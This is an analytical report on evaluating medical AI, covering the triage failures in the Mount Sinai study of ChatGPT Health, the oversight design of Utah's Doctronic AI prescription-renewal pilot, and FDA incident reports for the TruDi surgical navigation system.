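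If a model misjudges an asthma attack in a white man, it will probably misjudge the same attack in a white woman. The second case adds a little information about the effect of sex but almost none about how the model handles other emergencies. One of the journal's reviewers objected on these grounds that the study had not really run 960 tests if the variations hardly changed the product's answers.

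Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per vignette and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The published counts for the four original emergency vignettes give a *ρ* of about 0.62. With 16 responses each, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.62, or about 10, so the 64 responses carry about as much information as six independent ones. The margin of error on the 52% grows from 12 percentage points to about 39. Even that understates the uncertainty, because the four vignettes describe only two illnesses.

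The 16 variations are better suited to testing whether a detail that shouldn't matter changes the advice, which is what they were designed to do. In the vignettes where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The study's odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but dividing the raw odds, 32/208 by 8/232, gives only 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same vignette, which can exceed the raw ratio when some vignettes shift much more easily than others.

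The study's abstract describes these comments as playing down the symptoms, but according to the methods section, some raised a false alarm. Counting cases with and without a comment, 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changes after a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clearly urgent cases, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment than without one. The odds ratio is good evidence that a friend's opinion can change a borderline decision, but it does not show that reassurance made ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

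Race had no statistically significant effect, but the data are far from ruling one out. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, the product under-triaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients. Sixteen responses are too few to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

### A crisis banner that came and went

ChatGPT sometimes displays a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers tested seven scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts, again with two versions of each scenario and 16 variations of each version. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses.

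In one scenario, a 27-year-old man had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. Normal blood results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so this is strong evidence of a fault in the banner, even though it comes from one patient. ChatGPT Health still advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours every time, which the physicians considered acceptable.

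Ramaswamy and colleagues also call the pattern inverted, because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not identified a method. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 23 of 96 responses when they had no method in mind and 16 of 96 when they did. In each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. The counts support the finding that the banner was unpredictable, but they can't show that it was generally less likely to appear for people at higher risk.

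### Forced to choose a letter

An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to the medical magazine Pulse. The spokesperson added that the company continuously updates the model.

The first objection has some merit. The researchers told the product to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. A journal reviewer had suggested letting it answer freely and then sorting the answers by urgency. The researchers kept the letters because they were easy to score consistently, and acknowledged the limitation. They also argued that the product was unlikely to do better with real users because they give less complete information, but real users can also answer the product's questions.

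In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the version of each vignette with a white male patient, no comment and no barrier to care. They also had the vignettes rewritten in a patient's words, and a physician checked the rewrites. The table shows under-triage on the four vignettes used to calculate the 52% figure.

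| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's words | One letter | 21% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50% |

The result looked worse when the models could answer freely. When the ketoacidosis vignette omitted blood results, a typical free-text answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The two language models used to classify the answers labelled this "within 24–48 hours", which the benchmark treats as a failure. A patient who followed the advice might well reach hospital in time, but one who had no meter and ignored the instruction to go to the emergency department might not.

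The effect can also go the other way. In the same team's earlier experiment with its own asthma scenario, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores triage performance, but they now say that this does not hold in general.

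They also question the asthma scenario, because their physician did not agree that this patient clearly needed an emergency department. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses, so excluding it reduces the rate to 5 of 32, or 16%. One physician's opinion does not overturn the judgement of three who worked from guidelines, but the headline figure is fragile because it depends so much on one disputed case.

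The replication doesn't explain away the ketoacidosis failures, however, because ChatGPT Health had also answered correctly in January on the one variation the replication used. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variations of the symptoms-only version on two models, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in only 9. The details that Mount Sinai varied, which the main replication left out, may therefore matter for some models.

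Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. They propose test conversations with patient replies written in advance, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. This would answer much of OpenAI's objection while keeping the test repeatable.

A scripted patient always understands the advice, but Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a randomised study in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct guidance. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses both studies and argues that the real test of these products will be how they perform in real-world triage.

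### Which version failed?

OpenAI's second objection is that the model keeps changing, which also makes its products harder to check. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini in early January. They tested the four classic emergencies and five of the seven suicide scenarios on January 27, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model by then. The perfect score on classic emergencies and the failures on asthma may therefore come from different versions.

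| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, January 9–11 | All 60 Mount Sinai vignettes, one variation each | 80.0% within the accepted range |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, outside ChatGPT Health | The same vignettes and prompt (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4, outside ChatGPT Health | The same vignettes and prompt (Fraile Navarro and colleagues) | 80.8% |

On this test, the newer models did about as well as the product had in January. ChatGPT Health may still have improved since then, because the product adds its own instructions and safeguards to the underlying model, and researchers who test a model through the developer interface don't test those additions.

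*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a better result for a later version. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 7 of 150 responses to questions about breathing problems, including 4 of the 50 responses to high-risk questions (8%). With only 50 cases, the true rate for similar high-risk questions could be about 3% to 19%. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the drop from 52% to 8% does not measure progress.

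A model's stated confidence is little help in finding its errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies between them and reported high confidence every time.

OpenAI had changed both the product and the models by the time it opened the service to adult users across the United States on July 23. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), connected health information now works across ordinary conversations, because over 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated section. Free users had GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol. Five months after the Mount Sinai study appeared, most people would no longer be using the version it tested.

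An outside tester could rerun a fixed set of scenarios after every update, but only if OpenAI announced the updates and identified the version behind each answer. If OpenAI also kept old versions available, researchers could check whether a disputed failure was real. Publishing the scenarios, as Mount Sinai did, lets others repeat the test, but a tester also needs private ones that the developer can't train on.

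### What only the company can see

OpenAI has evidence that no outsider can collect. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that automated monitors had found 71% fewer health responses with a possible factual problem than two months earlier. The comparison drew on billions of messages a week, far more than any scenario test could cover.

But OpenAI did not give the rate itself. If it had fallen from 1% to 0.29%, a billion responses would still include 2.9 million with a flagged problem. Outsiders also can't tell how many errors the monitors miss, or whether people had started asking easier questions.

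OpenAI also reported that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. This was a demanding comparison, based on 3,500 reviewed responses, but the company chose the conversations and decided what to publish. For the July launch, it said that physicians had tested the product extensively but gave no results. Outsiders couldn't distinguish good internal tests from selective reporting, even if the company published more of its own summaries.

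Neither side has published what happened to patients after they read the advice. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports that studies of triage tools in ordinary health services have come closer to measuring this. Under-triage in those studies ranged from 2% to 17%. In one study, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, and a test that scores only the advice would count those cases as successes.

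OpenAI could supply some of this evidence with outside help. It could ask users who have connected their hospital records to let independent researchers compare the advice ChatGPT Health gave with what happened next. The researchers would need to choose the sample, know which version gave each answer, and be free to publish. The records would miss people who never sought care, and users who connect their records may differ from those who don't. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and did not take part in the Mount Sinai study, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". Independent evaluation of a consumer product like this one still depends largely on what the company chooses to share.

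## Utah's AI prescription renewals and review by physicians in phases

Utah law reserves prescription renewals for licensed clinicians, so Doctronic, a startup with a health chatbot, needed the state's permission for its AI to do them. The state could therefore make evidence a condition of permission. OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to launch ChatGPT Health, so outsiders had nothing to offer it in exchange for data. In October 2025, Utah agreed to let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, with physicians reviewing every decision at first and a small sample later. In the first published results, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended.

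### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, it is the final version, which the company, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to 12 more.

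The licensing division promised not to take enforcement action over the AI authorising renewals without a licence. It also promised not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI and is involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber, so a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who has never looked at the case.

Utah did not waive privacy or cybersecurity law, and patients can still sue if the AI harms them. The state can't waive federal law. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's AI does, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press'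 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Suppose a man in rural Utah has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. He creates an account, proves his identity and photographs the bottle. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national prescription database. He then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software sends his pharmacy a renewal marked as coming from an AI. Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that a renewal would cost the patient $4.

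The AI may renew only drugs on an agreed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. The AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

### Three phases without a pass mark

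| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to physicians and an annual review |

In the first two phases, the physicians judge whether each decision was clinically appropriate. They also check how well the AI took the patient's medication history, screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms.

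Press reports have described the phases differently from the signed agreement. Medical Economics reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. Under the agreement, the threshold is 250 patients in total, and sampling begins only in the third phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) describes the second and third phases as the agreement does.

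A separate 250-patient threshold for each drug class would have been much stricter. The drug list has at least nine classes, so physicians would have had to review at least 2,250 decisions. With a single threshold, the AI could finish the first phase having renewed many prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and hardly any for anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding.

Even without that problem, 250 patients is a small number. By the rule of three, if none of them received an unsafe renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 patients also had none, the limit would fall to 0.24%. In the third phase, physicians would find rare errors slowly. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and two were dangerous, physicians reviewing a random 10% would find a dangerous one every five months on average. If they reviewed 5%, it would take ten months, and the AI would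 have issued about 20 dangerous renewals by then.

The agreement lists measures for each phase but doesn't say what results would count as passing or failing. The first-phase measures cover the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, patient satisfaction, and speed. The state told its medical licensing board that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase.

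Utah's second agreement does have pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews maintenance psychiatric drugs, and according to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have failed, although it covers a much wider range of drugs.

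Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each group physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the AI. The report must include observations from Doctronic's own physicians and a random selection of redacted cases. Doctronic must also report complaints and any adverse health outcomes it becomes aware of. The agreement doesn't require the company to follow up with patients, so it may never learn that a patient was hospitalized after a bad renewal.

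Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. These are strong powers, but the agreement sets no number or type of injuries that would automatically stop the pilot. Officials would have to decide whether to stop it under pressure, with the company and its customers hoping the service continues.

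### The evidence before launch

In its application, Doctronic cited a study that compared the AI's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Both of the company's founders co-authored the study.

The leading diagnoses matched in 81% of the 500 cases, but the plans differed in only four. The plans therefore matched in at least 91 of the 95 cases where the diagnoses did not. Different illnesses often have the same treatment, but agreement that high also suggests that a match was defined loosely.

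A bigger problem is that the study tested a different task. An urgent-care patient describes a new complaint, whereas a patient renewing a blood pressure drug may feel well but be in danger from a kidney problem that only a blood test would reveal. The study therefore provides little evidence about renewals, but Doctronic's promotional page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, still quotes the 99.2% figure.

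### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed those disputed cases, at least one physician had accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

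| Per 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 22 |
| AI passed the request to a physician | 280 |
| Physician agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

News accounts give the results as percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The pilot was still in its first phase, so the results probably cover a few hundred requests at most. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure is about 86% to 94%.

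The second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second physician reversed 43 of these 65 disagreements, which raised the rate from 91% to 97%. Approving the same share of disputed cases at random would have had the same effect. To catch mistaken approvals as well as mistaken disagreements, second physicians would also have had to recheck the 655 renewals that the first had accepted. If they had questioned 5% of those, the reviewing physicians would have unanimously accepted 86% of all renewals.

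Some of the first physicians' doubts may well have been excessive, and two careful doctors can disagree about whether a patient needs a blood test. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but the published percentages don't show this. The second physician sided with the first in only about a third of the disputed cases, but those were the hardest cases. To measure how often physicians normally agree, the state would need two of them to judge a random sample of all requests, neither knowing the other's answer.

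An agreement rate should also be compared with a baseline. If physicians would have renewed the 87 requests that they thought the AI had passed on too cautiously, they favoured renewal in 742 of every 1,000. A program that approved every request would then have agreed with them 74% of the time. The AI and the first physicians agreed in 848 of every 1,000, which is above that baseline by less than the 91% might suggest.

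The important cases for safety are those that need a doctor's attention. Physicians thought more information or a physician's decision was needed in 258 of every 1,000 requests. The AI passed 193 of those to a physician, or 75%, and recommended renewal in the other 65. Among cases where neither physician accepted the renewal, it passed on 193 of 215, or 90%. These figures don't show that the missed cases were dangerous. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk.

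### When agreement is a poor sign

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with it and still be wrong. Suppose a woman asks to renew an antidepressant and does not mention that another doctor recently diagnosed her with bipolar disorder, which may make the drug risky for her. The diagnosis isn't in the pharmacy database either. The AI recommends renewal, the physician sees nothing unusual in her answers and agrees, and Doctronic counts the case as a success.

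Careless review also raises the agreement rate. Suppose 2% of the AI's recommended renewals are unsafe, and physicians correctly accept all the safe ones. Agreement is 98% if they catch every unsafe renewal and 99% if they miss half. Legion's rule requires agreement above 98%, so the AI would pass only if physicians missed some of the unsafe renewals.

Doctronic's reviewers questioned one in eleven recommended renewals, so they were not simply approving everything, though automation bias may still grow over time. The agreement figures also come from the company's own physicians rather than independent ones, although nothing suggests that they misreported anything.

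The state could plant errors to measure how many the physicians catch. An independent pharmacist could write 100 cases in which the prescription should not be renewed, attach a confident AI recommendation to renew to each, and mix them with ordinary requests. If the physicians stopped only 70, the state would know that their approval was a weak safeguard. The agreement doesn't require such a test. Without one, the state can't tell whether physicians are agreeing with the AI more often because it is getting better or because they are paying less attention.

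### The licensing board asks for a halt

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also objected that nobody had told the board about the agreement until the system was live.

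The state refused the next day. It replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before the pharmacy received it, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and it invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. It also complained that the board members had acted outside a public meeting.

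This is a good answer for the first phase, if the physicians' review works, but it doesn't address what happens when that review ends. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, made the objection more precisely in a June letter. It acknowledged the current review but opposed letting an AI approve renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability". It also noted that a doctor may discover that a patient's condition has worsened when handling a renewal request. By July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News.

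Other critics accept AI prescribing in principle. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something non-human. He wants common standards that such systems must meet before they practise, like doctors' training and exams. Utah's arrangement tests the AI while it treats patients, as the UK proposal for staged authorisation would. That is easier to justify while a physician checks every prescription in advance than in the second phase, when a patient may have taken the drug for days before anyone reviews the prescription. The agreement sets no deadline for those later reviews, though the state says they must happen "soon after" the prescription.

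### What the state found when it looked again

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published a memo proposing several changes. Some of the changes addressed concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly.

The office now wanted flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, taken off the drug list. Clinical experts had left it on when they reviewed the list and removed several other drugs before launch. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the office wanted the AI to ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal and pass any positive answer to a physician. It also wanted a physician visit after about 90 days and recent laboratory results on file.

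The same memo says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the office's proposal to require laboratory results for the anti-clotting drugs and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts. Agreement rates would probably not have exposed these problems, because a physician may see no apixaban renewals in the first 250 patients. A pharmacist reading the list can spot the risk in minutes.

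The office also read Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but a lawyer for the company could have cited these terms against them. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, had also found the contract unclear about who is accountable for injuries, according to TechTarget. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet decided how liability works in such cases.

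The longest part of the memo is about missing medical records. A pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected, while a clinic's record may show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the clinic's record or hold a video visit, but chose to have it recommend these steps and document patients' reasons for declining.

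The office gave two main arguments against strictly requiring a full record. First, many ordinary renewals also happen without one, since busy clinics approve requests in batches and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber. Second, the requirement would exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The first argument is weaker because, as the office acknowledges, a pharmacist may know the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness. People without a regular doctor may benefit most from quick renewals, but they are also less likely to have anyone else who would notice a mistake.

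The state's slides later listed changes to the pilot, including better access to records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. People who read the documents and questioned the design prompted these improvements. The licensing board could have raised the same concerns before launch, because the parties signed the agreement more than ten weeks before the state announced it.

### The cost of missed doses

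Doctronic bases its case on the harm to patients who can't get their medicine. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30% of the problem to "friction", such as having no refills left or being unable to afford the drug. That would be 37,500 deaths a year nationally, or about 375 in Utah, which has roughly 1% of the country's population.

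Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because they don't make drugs cheaper. The argument still deserves weight, because a patient who waits weeks for an appointment may stop taking a drug that prevents strokes. A safety review that counted only the AI's mistakes would miss that harm. Excessive caution can also do harm, although the state called it "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

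The state acknowledged in its earlier update that it had no robust evidence of benefit, and had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases. A pilot of this size can't detect a change in deaths, but pharmacy records could show how many days patients went without their medicine. The state could compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed through a clinic. It could also give the AI's test cases to the clinic staff who ordinarily handle renewals. If the staff approved as many unsafe renewals as the AI did, the office's argument about ordinary practice would have much better support.

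### More companies, broader tasks

About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase and that the state had begun an independent review. The state's slides describe this review as third-party validation of the data Doctronic reports. It would show whether the company counted correctly, but not whether the physicians missed errors, unless the validators judged the original cases independently with access to patients' full records. A separate outside security test had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the state judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users.

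The programme expanded before the state had announced any findings from the independent review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI in October and reported that the large health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the new companies are moving into renewals for chronic diseases and first prescriptions for acne. The slides also included a request for the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

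Mello considered most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk, but she had warned that approving one use of AI would quickly lead to many more. A first prescription is a different task from a renewal because no clinician has yet decided that the patient needs the drug. Doctronic's renewal results are therefore weak evidence for acne prescriptions, just as its urgent-care study was weak evidence for renewals. Mello has since joined the group that advises the state on health care AI, so she can now raise such objections before a launch.

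### What to ask of an oversight plan

A plan that includes "physician review" should state what the physician sees and when. The safest arrangement is for physicians to decide from the patient's answers and medical record before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, so a company might do it for only a random tenth of cases. Comparing those decisions with the rest would show how much the recommendation influences physicians. The plan should also state how much time physicians have for each case, because a physician with 200 renewals to review in an hour has 18 seconds for each.

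The pass mark should count unsafe approvals separately from excessive caution, because a single agreement rate gives a dangerous renewal and an unnecessary referral the same weight. It should apply to each group of higher-risk drugs as well as to the total. In Utah, the company could automate renewals of allergy tablets first, while physicians kept checking every anticoagulant renewal. In the third phase, physicians could review all renewals of the riskiest drugs and 5% of the others, which would use their time better than a purely random sample.

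The reviewer should then ask what would send the AI back to an earlier phase. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests where it had been too cautious. This might correctly approve many of the 87 overcautious cases in every 1,000, but also some of the 193 that physicians wanted to see. The agreement's thresholds are based on the number of patients, regardless of which version of the software they used. If the company loosened the AI after the 240th patient, only ten more would have to use the new version before physicians stopped checking prescriptions in advance.

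## The TruDi surgical navigation system and what incident records can show

Doctronic must tell Utah about any harm to patients that it learns of, and medical device makers have a similar duty to the FDA. In February 2026 Reuters used reports to the FDA to investigate the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the device. In the three years or so before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to the investigation, which Tuoi Tre News carried. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

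Most of the injury reports, all of them unconfirmed, allege that the system showed the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Reportedly, cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two people had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the device or its AI had caused any injury. Integra is right that such reports can prove little, but that also means they can't rule out the device as a cause.

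### Several ways to show the wrong position

A navigation system tracks the tip of an instrument and marks its position on a scan of the patient's head, because surgeons often can't see the arteries and nerves they are working close to. According to Acclarent, TruDi's machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A fault in that software might mislead the surgeon, as might a badly calibrated instrument or a poor match between the scan and the patient.

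In November 2021, a month after Acclarent publicised TruDi's new AI features, it recalled 1,543 TruDi suction instruments for a fault of this more ordinary kind, incorrect calibration, according to RegDataLab (2021). The stated risks included damage to the carotid artery, which supplies the brain.

A second recall, in September 2023, did involve software. When surgeons used version 2.3.1 with certain curettes (scraping instruments), the screen showed the tip in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI, so readers can't tell whether the change involved the AI. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using those curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

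A surgeon could have described any of these faults the same way, by reporting that the instrument was not where the screen showed it.

### Two patients and their lawsuits

Erin Ralph had a stroke after a sinus operation in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one after hers in May 2023. In this type of operation, a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the sinus opening. Both women are suing in Texas and allege that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. Fernihough's suit also claims that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the technology. Like the hallucination rate that Pieces advertised, this figure means little without a definition. Labelling 80% of the structures on a scan correctly is very different from locating 80% of instrument tips to within two millimetres.

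Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Both suits were still pending in February 2026, and Reuters could not verify the patients' claims. The two recalls concerned suction instruments and curettes, so neither clearly explains the strokes. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. That could reflect how often he used the system, how he used it, or chance. Nobody has published how many TruDi operations he or any other surgeon has performed.

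Before suing, Ralph had asked a court to make Acclarent answer questions and hand over documents about the AI, including who supplied it and whether the company's own engineers had redesigned the software. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed the order in June 2024, two weeks before she expected to lose the right to sue. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) held that she had not shown why the benefit would outweigh the burden on the company. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement that would name the AI's supplier and say whether the FDA had approved the AI's inclusion.

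Texas courts limit these early requests so that people can't search a company's files before making a claim. As a result, a patient had to sue to find out whether she had good reason to. A court order also restricts access to some evidence in the two lawsuits. Reuters could not read that evidence, and other hospitals that use TruDi presumably can't either.

### Who has to report

The FDA publishes device reports in a database long known as MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Federal rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Manufacturers must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and they judge that likelihood themselves.

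Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, normally within ten working days. They needn't report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Doctors, nurses and patients can report any problem but don't have to. The FDA also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that send in reports and work with the agency to interpret them.

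Hospitals report most serious injuries to the manufacturer, so the public often reads the manufacturer's account of what happened. A company can file a report without admitting that its product was at fault. This encourages reporting, but it also means that the database contains many events in which the device may have played no part. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that it removes trade secrets from them.

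### From eight reports to a hundred

TruDi's reports rose about twelvefold after the AI arrived, from 8 to at least 100. The second period was also longer, roughly four years compared with three, so the yearly number rose about ninefold. Chance can't explain an increase of that size. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × failures per operation × share of failures reported

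The table applies this to an invented device whose reports rise exactly twelvefold.

| | Operations | Share of failures reported | Reports | Actual failures | Failures per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 10,000 | 20% | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| After, if use doubles | 20,000 | 40% | 96 | 240 | 12 |
| After, if use rises sixfold | 60,000 | 40% | 96 | 240 | 4 |
| After, if use rises eightfold and reporting triples | 80,000 | 60% | 96 | 160 | 2 |

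The device becomes three times as dangerous in the second row, stays the same in the third and becomes half as dangerous in the fourth. Anyone who saw only the reports would see their number rise from 8 to 96 in every row.

Surgeons may have become more willing to report problems with TruDi. The 2023 recall notice asked customers to tell the company about any problems, and news of a lawsuit can also encourage reporting. Use may have grown too, as it often does in a product's early years. If the yearly number of operations and the share of failures reported both tripled, the ninefold rise in reports would involve no change in the failure rate. The 2023 recall record lists a quantity of 141 for the affected systems, but not how many operations surgeons performed with them.

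A higher failure rate would not prove that the AI was responsible, because a new software version usually contains other changes, and surgeons may attempt harder operations with a system they trust more. Integra could test whether the AI was responsible by comparing operations on the same version with the AI features on and off. An outsider can't make that comparison from FDA reports.

The reports are still a reason to investigate. Their content is more informative than their number, because several surgeons' reports of the same kind of location error are better evidence of a shared fault than a hundred unrelated complaints.

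### Counting reports across all AI devices

Reuters also counted reports about every product on the FDA's list of AI devices, which then had 1,357 entries. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of them, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

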